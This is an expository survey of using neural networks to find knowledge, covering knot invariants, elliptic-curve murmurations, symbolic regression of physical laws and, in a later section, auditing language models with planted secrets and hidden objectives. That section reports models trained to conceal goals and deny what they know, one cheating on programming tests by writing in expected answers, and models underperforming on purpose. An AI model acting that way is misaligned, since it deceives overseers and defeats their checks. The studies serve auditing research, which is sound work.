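In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Two knots are the same if one can be moved into the shape of the other without cutting it. Mathematicians tell knots apart using invariants, quantities that stay the same however the knot moves. Some invariants come from algebra and others from geometry, and mathematicians knew of almost no connections between the two. Davies, Veličković and colleagues looked for a connection by training a network to predict an algebraic invariant from geometric ones (*Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, 2021).

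The algebraic invariant was the signature, an even whole number that mathematicians can calculate from a surface whose edge is the knot. The signature also sets a minimum number of holes for any surface that the knot bounds in a four-dimensional ball. If the signature is −8, the surface must have at least four holes.

The geometric invariants describe the space around the knot. For most knots, this space has a natural hyperbolic geometry, in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. The knot uniquely determines this geometry, so measurements such as the volume of the space are properties of the knot.

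The network predicted the signature correctly for 78% of the knots it had not seen, compared with a baseline of 25%, and it was never wrong by more than 2. This suggested that a relationship existed but not what it was. Davies and colleagues then used attribution, calculating a score for each input:

rᵢ = average over all knots of |∂L/∂xᵢ|

Here xᵢ is one of the geometric invariants and L is the network's loss. A high score means a small change in that invariant changes the loss a lot.

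Three numbers stood out, all describing the cusp, a tube-shaped region around the knot. The surface of the tube is a torus, which unrolls into a flat parallelogram. One side, λ, runs along the knot, and the other, μ, goes around it. If λ lies along the horizontal axis, the three numbers are the length of λ and the two coordinates of μ. Mathematicians treat μ as a complex number, so these coordinates are its real and imaginary parts.

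A second network, trained on only these three numbers, did as well as the first. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls this decisive evidence that the cusp contains almost all the information about the signature. But the first network was wrong 22% of the time, so the comparison shows only that the cusp contains almost all the information that network used.

The mathematicians on the team combined the three numbers into a new quantity, the natural slope:

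slope(K) = Re(λ/μ) = λ · Re(μ) / |μ|²

Re means the real part. The slope measures how far the parallelogram is from having right angles. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) gives the stevedore knot as a simple example, with a λ of 3.93 and a μ of 0.72 + 1.02i. Its slope is therefore about 1.83, and its signature is 0. A more complicated knot has a slope of −18.6 and a signature of −8. For both knots, the slope is close to twice the signature. A straight-line model using the slope alone matched the original network's 78%.

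#### The conjecture that failed

The team first conjectured that the difference between the two quantities could not be much larger than the volume. For some constants c₁ and c₂, every hyperbolic knot K would satisfy

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂

where σ(K) is the signature and vol(K) is the volume of the space around the knot. Several large datasets supported this. The mathematicians then built about 36,000 unusual knots from braids, specifically to break the conjecture, and found counterexamples.

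Twisting three parallel strands of a knot shows what goes wrong. After q full twists in the same direction, the slope is roughly −9q and twice the signature is roughly −8q, so the gap grows by about 1 with each twist. The volume, however, stays below a fixed limit. What changes is the injectivity radius, inj(K). This is the radius of the largest ball that fits everywhere outside the cusp without overlapping itself, and it shrinks as the twisting makes part of the space very narrow. The corrected theorem takes this into account:

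|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) / inj(K)³

The injectivity radius had also ranked fairly high in the attribution scores. The radius is rarely very small in practice, so the bound is useful. The largest value of c that any knot in the data required was about 0.234, and the team suggests that 0.3 may be enough for all knots. The team also proved a version that replaces the injectivity radius with corrections for short closed paths around the knot.

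The theorem is new knowledge, and its proof does not depend on the network. People defined the slope, found the counterexamples and wrote the proof, although AI systems can now prove theorems when asked.

#### How much did the network contribute?

Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, breaks the knot project into eleven steps and finds that only two used machine learning. Davis thinks conventional statistics would probably have found the same relationship, because there were millions of examples and only about a dozen inputs, three of which mattered. This is a fair criticism. The team could probably have learned much the same thing without calculating any gradients, by leaving out one input at a time and retraining.

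Davis accepts that the network played a larger role in the other result from Davies and colleagues, which concerns permutations, or ways of reordering a list. Certain pairs of permutations are each associated with a polynomial and a large graph. According to a 40-year-old conjecture, the graph alone determines the polynomial. Some of these graphs have more than 360,000 nodes, so mathematicians had little hope of spotting a pattern by eye.

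A network predicted the polynomial's coefficients from the graph with accuracies of 63% to 98%. When the researchers gave it a part of the graph suggested by earlier work, accuracy rose to between 95.6% and 99%. They used attribution to find the nodes that mattered most to the predictions. Each edge in the graph stands for swapping two items in the list, and swaps involving the first or last item were surprisingly common among the important nodes. The network had not been told which edge stood for which swap.

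This led the mathematicians to split each graph into two simpler parts along those edges. They proved that, for every graph, one such split gives the polynomial through an explicit formula. They also conjectured that every such split works, and found no exception in about three million cases. A proof would settle the original question. The attribution had highlighted something the experts did not expect, in graphs too large for them to study directly.

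### Murmurations of elliptic curves

The discovery of murmurations shows a looser connection between a trained model and a mathematical result. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to a certain kind of cubic equation, such as y² + y = x³ − x. Number theorists want to know how many of these solutions consist of rational numbers. A curve with finitely many rational solutions has rank 0, and a higher rank means, roughly, more of them. Mathematicians have no proven method for calculating the rank of every curve.

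It is much easier to count solutions using remainders. For a prime p, one counts the pairs of whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for which both sides of the equation leave the same remainder when divided by p. By convention, one extra solution "at infinity" is added to make the total, #Eₚ. Number theorists then compare this total with p + 1:

aₚ = p + 1 − #Eₚ

The curve above has 16 ordinary solutions for p = 11, so a₁₁ = 12 − 17 = −5.

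He, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe in *Murmurations* how machine learning led them to a pattern in these numbers. They represented each curve as a list of its aₚ values and trained a logistic regression to predict its rank. The model reached a precision of 0.961 when separating rank 0 from rank 1, and 0.975 when ranks 0, 1 and 2 were mixed together. The lists for different ranks therefore had to differ systematically, and a natural first step was to compare their averages.

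The researchers grouped curves of similar complexity by whether their rank was even or odd, and averaged aₚ across each group. These are three of the values for one small group:

| Prime p | Average aₚ, even rank | Average aₚ, odd rank |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.77 | −2.26 |
| 53 | −1.48 | 1.51 |
| 97 | 0.70 | −1.79 |

The two averages of aₚ repeatedly swap places as p increases, although number theorists expected curves of higher rank to have more solutions and therefore lower values of aₚ. Groups of more complex curves have longer waves, but after rescaling, the peaks and crossings line up even though the groups share no curves.

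The same pattern could also be read from the weights of a fitted model. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the aₚ values that varies most from curve to curve. When He and colleagues plotted the 564 weights in this sum, one for each prime below 4,096, they saw the same waves, even though the method had no information about rank.

But that model was only a weighted sum, and the classifier helped mainly by being accurate, which gave the researchers a reason to compare averages. More elaborate tools helped less. Attribution and neural network filters also detect murmurations, but they mostly show the Mestre–Nagao sums, formulas that number theorists already used to estimate rank. He and colleagues say the key step was choosing how to represent and average the data. Experts at a 2023 workshop said the pattern could have been spotted in data from the 1950s.

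*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) proposes, half-jokingly, a "Birch Test" for discoveries made by AI. One requirement is that the AI makes the discovery without human involvement. Murmurations would fail it, since people chose the groups and the averages. The essay reports that no major conjecture has yet passed the whole test. It also argues that accuracy without interpretation is not mathematics.

Mathematicians have since proved parts of what the averages suggested. *Variations on murmurations* (Martin, 2025) reports that Nina Zubrilina proved that murmurations exist in a large family of modular forms, functions closely related to elliptic curves. Her proof appeared in a journal in 2025. *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height* (2025) explains that such families are easier to handle because mathematicians have exact formulas for the averages. Alex Cowan has a result for elliptic curves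 themselves, but it depends on unproven conjectures. According to *Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height* (2026), nobody had proved an explicit formula for the pattern in elliptic curves as of November 2026.

### Fitting formulas to a network's messages

Physicists often want an equation, and symbolic regression searches for one automatically. It combines variables, constants and operations such as addition and division into candidate formulas, keeps those that fit the data well without being too long, alters them and tries again. But the number of possible formulas grows so fast that the search becomes impractical with many variables.

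Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, used a neural network to break the problem into smaller pieces. Their graph network predicts the acceleration of each particle in a group:

aᵢ = g(particle i, Σⱼ f(particle i, particle j))

The functions f and g are both small neural networks. For each pair of particles, f produces a "message", which is a list of numbers. The full network adds up the messages that reach particle i, and g turns the total into the particle's acceleration. This resembles Newtonian mechanics, where a body's acceleration is the sum of the forces on it divided by its mass.

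After training, researchers can search for a formula for f and, separately, one for g. If each search covers a billion candidates, the two cover two billion in total, whereas searching for both formulas at once would cover a billion times a billion pairs.

This works only if the messages are simple enough to describe. If a message has 100 numbers, the network could spread a force across all of them. Cranmer and colleagues therefore either limited each message to as many numbers as the simulation had dimensions, or allowed 100 numbers but penalized large values, much as a sparse autoencoder does. They then scored how well the true forces accounted for the numbers that varied most, with 1 being a perfect match.

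| Simulated force, in two dimensions | 100 numbers, no penalty | 2 numbers | 100 numbers, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Springs | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Electric charges | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 |

The restricted messages usually matched the forces, though not necessarily along the horizontal and vertical axes. For example, one number in a message might be 0.6 times the horizontal force plus 0.8 times the vertical force. The penalty does not guarantee a readable message, since it failed completely for electric charges. The unrestricted messages scored low but may still have contained the force, because the test examined only two of the 100 numbers.

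The last steps are to fit a formula to each part of the network, replace each part with its formula, and adjust the constants to fit the original data. The team recovered known force laws this way.

They then tried a problem with no known answer. Dark matter collects in clumps called halos, and the team trained a network to predict the concentration of dark matter around a halo from the properties of neighboring halos. Like the network, the formula they extracted adds up a contribution from each neighbor and converts the total into a prediction. The formula was new, and it worked better than the network on data unlike the training data. However, it summarizes how dark matter behaves in a simulation, so astronomers would still have to check it against observations and explain why it holds.

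### Recovering gravitation from the solar system

*Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), a review, describes this formula together with a later result that used the same approach on the real solar system. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, trained a graph network on 30 years of NASA data for 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. The network had to predict each body's acceleration from the positions of the others:

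aᵢ = (1/vᵢ) Σⱼ f(vᵢ, vⱼ, rⱼ − rᵢ)

Here rⱼ − rᵢ is the displacement from one body to the other, and vᵢ is a single number that the network learns for each body. The researchers did not give the network the masses, but vᵢ plays the role of mass because dividing by it gives the equation the form of Newton's second law, acceleration = force/mass. They also required the forces that two bodies exert on each other to be equal and opposite, which is Newton's third law. They used only relative positions, and rotated the data at random during training so that no direction in space was special.

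They then applied symbolic regression to 500 examples of the inputs and outputs of f. The best formula was Newton's law of gravitation:

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

New estimates of the masses using this formula matched the true values almost perfectly. The formula also predicted the orbits much more accurately than the network it came from. A short equation can leave out the network's small errors, and it still works at distances outside the network's training data.

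Lemos and colleagues supplied two of Newton's laws of motion and recovered his law of gravitation. They acknowledge this and argue that no method can discover a theory without some assumptions. Their result shows that a network can learn a correct law from data when its design includes a place for that law, but a general-purpose model may not organize its knowledge the same way.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

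In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the general-purpose type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions.

Vafa and colleagues tested what the transformer had learned by giving it new tasks. In Newtonian mechanics, an orbit's future depends on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. A model that had organized its knowledge around these quantities should quickly learn others that depend on them. The researchers created 100 small tasks of this kind, with 100 examples each, and trained a separate copy of the transformer on each task.

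They compared the copies with a reference model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. Orbits in similar physical states should get similar answers across the tasks, but the transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

The team also trained the transformer to predict gravitational force. For the planets of our own solar system, it received the true force at 1% of the points and predicted the rest badly. The team then gave it a larger set of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression to its predictions, using five samples. The search returned five different formulas, including

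F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

The first doesn't include the distance between the bodies. A simple reference model that used the true state led to the correct law in all five samples, so the search could find it.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample, but the five unrelated formulas may not support this. Each sample was 1,000 points drawn at random from the same test set, and the same trained model made all the predictions. Symbolic regression always returns a formula, so the five could differ simply because the predictions followed no short formula. Either way, the model had not learned gravitation in a form it could use for a new task.

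A smaller test gave similar results for three language models from 2025, whose training data certainly included text about Newton. The models received an orbit and ten force values, not labeled as forces, and mostly failed to fill in the remaining values. Newer models might do better.

The team's experiments with the board game Othello suggest why a model can predict well without understanding. They trained models on lists of moves and then had them reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong, but it frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The models had kept the information needed to predict a legal next move and lost some of the rest.

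#### Kepler's law instead of Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the transformer failed because of how Vafa and colleagues had set it up. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so at the start of training it had no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues used linear probes and found that the model's representation of position was still badly distorted after training, so it could hardly calculate a force that depends on distance.

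They trained new transformers on exact coordinates, adding a little noise so that the models learned to recover from their own errors. The new models predicted orbits well, but those given the previous 100 positions still did not represent force precisely. Probes of these models recovered the dimensions and orientation of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly. The models seemed to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it, which is closer to Kepler's account of the planets than to Newton's.

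When the researchers let a model see only two positions, probes recovered the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. A standard approximation shows why:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed. The last term corrects for its acceleration, a(t), which comes from gravity. When only two positions are known, calculating the acceleration is the most direct way to predict the third.

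The Newtonian model predicted less accurately than the other model because fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages out small errors, while calculating the next step from two positions does not. Someone who trained several models and inspected only the most accurate would therefore have found Kepler's ellipses. That would have been new knowledge about planets in 1600, but it would not explain why the orbits are ellipses or how an apple falls.

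Liu and colleagues' reply also has limits. Every orbit in their main dataset had the same central mass, so the force depended only on position, whereas Vafa and colleagues' model had to infer the masses too. Probes need a known target, so, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, extracting an unknown law would require another method, such as symbolic regression.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained a transformer to predict angular momentum, a quantity that stays constant along an orbit, as well as the next position. This improved its forecasts, even though the model did not use its angular momentum output to make them. But they warn that a model can get better at predicting a physical quantity without making better long-range forecasts.

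### Why extraction worked

Lemos and colleagues and Vafa and colleagues applied the same symbolic regression software to models of orbits. Lemos's team used a model with a small component that took two masses and a displacement and could only produce something like a force. Vafa's team used a transformer with 109 million parameters and no such component, so they had to train it further before it produced forces. The knot problem was also small, since three numbers accounted for nearly all of the network's predictive power and the mathematicians could plot them. By comparison, the dictionaries for protein models had thousands of features in every layer.

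Building in structure also limits what researchers can discover. The network that recovered gravitation could not have represented a force that depends on velocity, or one that acts more strongly on one body than on the other. The knot network could only relate invariants that mathematicians had already defined. Both methods are good at finding new relationships between familiar quantities. The natural slope was a new quantity, but people invented it after using the network to find which numbers to combine.

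Mistakes are also easier to find in mathematics and physics than in biology or medicine. A mathematician can calculate the slope and signature of another million knots, and a physicist can check a formula against recorded orbits. Even so, the first knot conjecture held on several large datasets and failed only when the mathematicians designed knots to violate it.

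## Language models with planted secrets: reading compared with asking

Researchers can both question and inspect a language model, so they can test whether inspection recovers more than good questions would. They can't run this test on AlphaZero or a protein model, because neither can be asked what it knows. For the test, researchers train a language model to hold a fact or pursue a goal that it does not reveal. Investigators who don't know the secret then try to recover it from the model's answers, its internals or both. Because the experimenters chose the secret, they can score every guess.

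### Three secrets

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, planted three kinds of secret. One set of models plays a guessing game, giving hints about a word such as "gold" without ever writing it. The word is also absent from their training conversations, so the models had to work it out from the hints. Another model receives a question with an instruction written in a simple code, and follows the instruction without revealing it. The third kind answers as if the user were a woman (or, in a second version, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender. In one training example, the female version recommends 18 milligrams of iron a day and the male version 8.

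The investigator was a small language model. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for, showed it one exchange in which the user demanded the secret, and then gave it extra evidence. The question-based evidence came from new answers by the model with the secret. The most successful methods had that model continue a text in which someone was already giving the secret away.

The internal evidence came from three tools that analyze activations. The logit lens applies the model's output stage to an earlier layer, as Sandmann and colleagues did with the chess network Leela. The second tool lists the words whose representations most resemble the activations, and the third uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

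| Secret | Exchange only | Best internal method | Best question-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret word | 1.1% | 4.1% | 7.2% |
| Hidden instruction | 13.4% | 52.2% | 96.8% |
| User's gender | 50.5% | 87.0% | 97.7% |

The investigator had five guesses at the hidden instruction, and the score measured how close the best guess came. Question-based methods did best in all three settings, although no method did well on the secret word.

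The table also makes the internal methods look better than they are, because a different one was best each time. Descriptions of SAE features gave 87% on gender but only 26% on the hidden instruction, while comparing activations with words gave 58% on gender and 52% on the instruction. An investigator who didn't already know the secrets would not know which method to trust.

The internal methods worked much better on the secret word when the user asked for a hint instead of demanding the word. The investigator's success rate rose from 42% with the exchange alone to 85% with the best internal evidence. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model has to use the word to give a hint, but can refuse a demand without using it. Activations contain what a model is computing for the current input, and the rest of its knowledge stays in its weights. Anyone looking for unknown knowledge in a model's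 activations therefore has to find inputs that make the model use it.

The way researchers plant a secret also affects how easy it is to read. In an earlier draft, the internal methods did unrealistically well at finding the secret word, because the models had trained on almost nothing but the guessing game and their activations were always biased towards the word. The team fixed this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

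### A hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, planted a goal in a model instead of a fact. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), the model first trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the automated graders that score a chatbot's answers during training. The study listed 52 preferences that all such graders supposedly share, including a liking for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and hide this. Its goal was to do whatever it believed the graders would reward.

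*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human investigators discovered the objective. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success at this task depended crucially on access to the model's training data. In later experiments, AI investigators could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on text that left out the invented documents. The SAE may therefore have worked mainly as a search engine, leading investigators to documents that described the graders' biases in plain English. A model trained on protein sequences or blood samples has no such documents in its training data.

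Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools on a larger scale. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, studied each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses. With conversation alone, it identified the behavior in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another language model to write many varied prompts, raised the rate to 58.0%.

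SAEs provided little benefit overall. Tools that read or alter activations helped most with models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had the weaker of two kinds of secrecy training. On these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger secrecy training, they lowered it by almost four percentage points.

The investigator sometimes failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expected. The SAE found features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A more capable investigator might have followed up on those features, so the low scores depend on the investigator's skill as well as on what the SAE found.

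Talking to a model is a strong method on its own. An agent described in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* held hundreds of conversations in parallel and uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviors. But Sheshadri and colleagues cite another exercise in which questioning was not enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose.

### Finding truth without labels

Linear probes need labels, so researchers cannot train one to detect truth on questions that nobody can answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, replaced the labels with the logical rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true.

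Their method takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It records the language model's activations for each version. The two versions differ in their last word as well as in their truth, so the method subtracts the average "Yes" activations from every "Yes" version, and does the same for "No". A probe then turns each set of activations into a probability that the version is true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training looks for the direction in activation space that makes this loss smallest, averaged over all the questions:

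loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would let the probe answer 0.5 every time, so the second term penalizes uncertain answers. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for their bias towards particular answers. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%, so the activations contained a good deal of information that the method missed.

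The team also tried to mislead the models by placing wrongly answered questions before the real one. This hardly affected most models, but one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on it rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seemed to still represent the truth while giving false answers, but Burns and colleagues note that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unusual format may have confused it. They did not test the method on a model that was lying.

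The loss does not depend on which answers are true. Suppose a probe gives "Yes" a probability of 1 for every question about animals and 0 for every other question, and does the reverse for "No". Its loss is zero, even though its outputs have nothing to do with the correct answers. If the activations carry such a pattern clearly enough, training may find that pattern instead of truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes a related criticism. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, the words "Yes" and "No", and the method assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge. It could be something else, such as what most people would believe.

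The loss also can't determine which end of the direction means "true", because swapping the ends doesn't change the loss. Burns and colleagues outline a way to decide without labels, but for their published accuracy they scored both possibilities against the correct answers and reported the better one.

### Language models that read activations

Other researchers train a language model to describe activations in words. Barez and colleagues class these methods separately from SAEs because the methods interpret an activation without splitting it into features.

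Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built readers that answer questions about another model's activations. Each reader starts as a copy of the model it will study. The user types a question after some placeholder symbols, and the program adds an activation v from the other model to the reader's own activation h at each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The formula rescales v to the length of h without changing its direction. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, v shrinks to a twentieth of its length. The team trained each reader on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about instructions given to the other model, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest the reader had to give the words just before or after the passage that produced the activations.

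Karvonen's team then tested the readers on the models from Cywiński and colleagues. The readers named the secret word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier internal method, and recovered the hidden instruction 59% of the time, against 52%. The comparison is not exact for the secret word, because the earlier figure was an average over three models and Karvonen's team describes a set of 20. Even so, 21% is well above the 7% for the best question-based method. Questioning was still far better at recovering the hidden instruction, succeeding 97% of the time. The readers had never trained on a model with a planted secret, and their own weights did not contain the secrets, so their correct answers must have come from the activations or from guessing.

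The team also tested facts that the models would readily give. The researchers taught models the tastes and origins of 100 fictional people, such as a Maria Silva whose favorite food might be pizza. They then took activations from a prompt containing only a name and asked the reader about that person. Readers for three open models were right about 14% of the time, and a reader for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. Asking the open models directly worked far better, giving correct answers more than 80% of the time.

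#### When the reader invents an answer

Karvonen and colleagues report that their readers often guess wrong without expressing uncertainty, because they were never trained to express it. A correct answer can also be misleading, because a reader may reconstruct the original text from the activations and then answer from the text, as anyone with a copy of it could.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reduced made-up answers by asking the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight attempts agreed. On a secret-word test, a single attempt was right 46.6% of the time. The agreement rule kept an answer in 19.4% of cases, and 94.3% of those answers were right. This is useful, but a reader can make the same mistake in all ten attempts, and the team could calculate the 94.3% only because it already knew the secret words.

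Reading can work better than asking. When a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, the original reader explained the reason better than the model itself did when given the full text, but the reader's average score was still only 2.1 out of 5. Bauer and colleagues add that in many settings a person could learn the same thing from the model's written reasoning.

A question also gives the reader something to build a false answer around. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one reader about a model's response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, and it invented an explanation about memorable brand names. Their main method therefore does without questions. A natural language autoencoder resembles an SAE, but its code is a passage of ordinary text instead of a list of numbers. One language model writes a description z of an activation h, and a second tries to rebuild h from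 the description alone. Training reduces

loss = ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The trained versions accounted for 60–80% of the variation in activations.

The loss rewards descriptions that help rebuild the activation, even if some of their statements are false. Given a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at neighboring words were more often true. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training continued. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that unsupported details increased with standard training, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting the model's behavior.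 In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims but also found that long training can make the method worse at some auditing tasks.

An intervention gives better evidence that the descriptions reflect something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of its activation at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and edited related words to match. They then converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activation. The model stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme, and about half the time it ended the second line with "mouse" or "house".

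#### The hidden objective again

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the model with the hidden objective, this time using AI investigators without access to its training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that investigators with the new tool found the objective in 12–15% of attempts, while those without it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. Some descriptions mentioned the fictional Oxford study.

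This is the clearest advantage of reading over asking in these experiments, but the researchers built the description-writer from a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained information from the invented documents. It may have mentioned the study partly because an activation triggered recall of that information, which would make the method partly a new way of questioning the model. The researchers also read a layer where earlier work had found a feature for the graders' biases. Versions trained on a later layer did not mention reward models. An investigator who didn't know the answer would have had to try several layers and decide which descriptions to believe.

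When investigators could search the early training data, which contained the invented documents, search alone worked well and the new tool added nothing.

### Beyond the answer key

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied unexpected behavior that arose without being planted. They changed parts of a prompt to find what caused the behavior, then asked AI investigators to predict the results. Investigators with tools for reading activations did no better than those who only read the transcript.

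All the planted secrets were facts or goals that a person could write down in a sentence. The investigators often knew what sort of answer to look for, and the experimenters could check each guess and adjust their tools. Someone looking for machine-unique knowledge has none of this help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model cannot put some of the information in its activations into words. None of these experiments tests whether either approach can recover knowledge that no person has.

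The result closest to a discovery involved a fault that nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had assumed the user was a native speaker of that language well before it replied. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. They had not known about these examples, but they could recognize the mistake as soon as they saw it.

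## Is the extracted knowledge really in the model, and is it true?

When researchers plant a secret in a language model, they can check every guess about it against the right answer. They can't do this for knowledge that people lack. A claim read from a model's internals can be wrong because it misdescribes what the model computes, or because the model itself is wrong about the world.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a model trained on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The model learned to predict a lower risk for patients with asthma. It was simple enough to read directly, so there was no doubt that it used this rule, but the rule was wrong about the world because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment had lowered their death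 rate. Sending these patients home because of the rule would have put them in danger.

The retinal study by Delavari and colleagues has the opposite weakness. Men's blood vessels branched more than women's in 400 new photographs, but nobody has shown that the network used branching to predict a patient's sex. Someone who only wants to know about eyes may not mind. Faithfulness still matters, because a model's accuracy is evidence only for the patterns it uses, not for any that the interpretability tool produced by itself.

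### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. A scan measures so many places that some will match by luck, and the analysis did not correct for this. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability tools produce similar false findings.

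They demonstrated this with a copy of BERT, an early language model, whose weights were random, so it had learned nothing. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. This is probably because random weights scramble the input without destroying the information in it. "Wonderful" and "awful" still produce different activations, and the probe can learn which is which. The information is in the activations, but it comes from the text rather than from anything the network learned.

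Attribution maps and the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can also look plausible after researchers randomize a network's weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs trained on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to SAEs trained on randomized copies of those models. Another language model described what each feature responded to, then used the description to pick out the words that activated it. In many cases, the descriptions worked about as well for the randomized copies as for the trained models, although the gap was wider in small models.

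Features in the randomized copies tended to respond to one word or a few at every layer. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The usual score measures how easy a feature is to describe, and a feature for a single word is always easy to describe, so a high score doesn't show that the model learned the feature in training.

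Méloux and colleagues propose a statistical test as a remedy. Researchers repeat the whole analysis on B copies of the network with random weights, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

A small p means random networks rarely do as well as the trained one. The team used 20 random copies, so the smallest possible value was 1/21, or about 0.048. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the trained network had to beat all 20, because a single random copy that did as well would raise p to 0.095. With more copies, one random network that did well by chance would raise p by less.

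The test rejected some findings and kept others, as a useful control should. In a trained BERT, probes for sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but none passed the test, though those in later layers came closer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, passed only in the middle layers. In a different language model, probes for the latitude and longitude of places passed in the last layers.

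Méloux and colleagues call beating a random network "a very low bar". It shows that training put something into the activations, but several incompatible explanations of what that is may all pass the test.

### Different dictionaries for the same activations

SAEs clearly have this problem. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations from the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. Each dictionary had about 131,000 features, and only 30% were shared. The overlap depends on dictionary size. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 92% of features reappeared in a second dictionary of 512 features, but only 55% in a second dictionary of 32,768.

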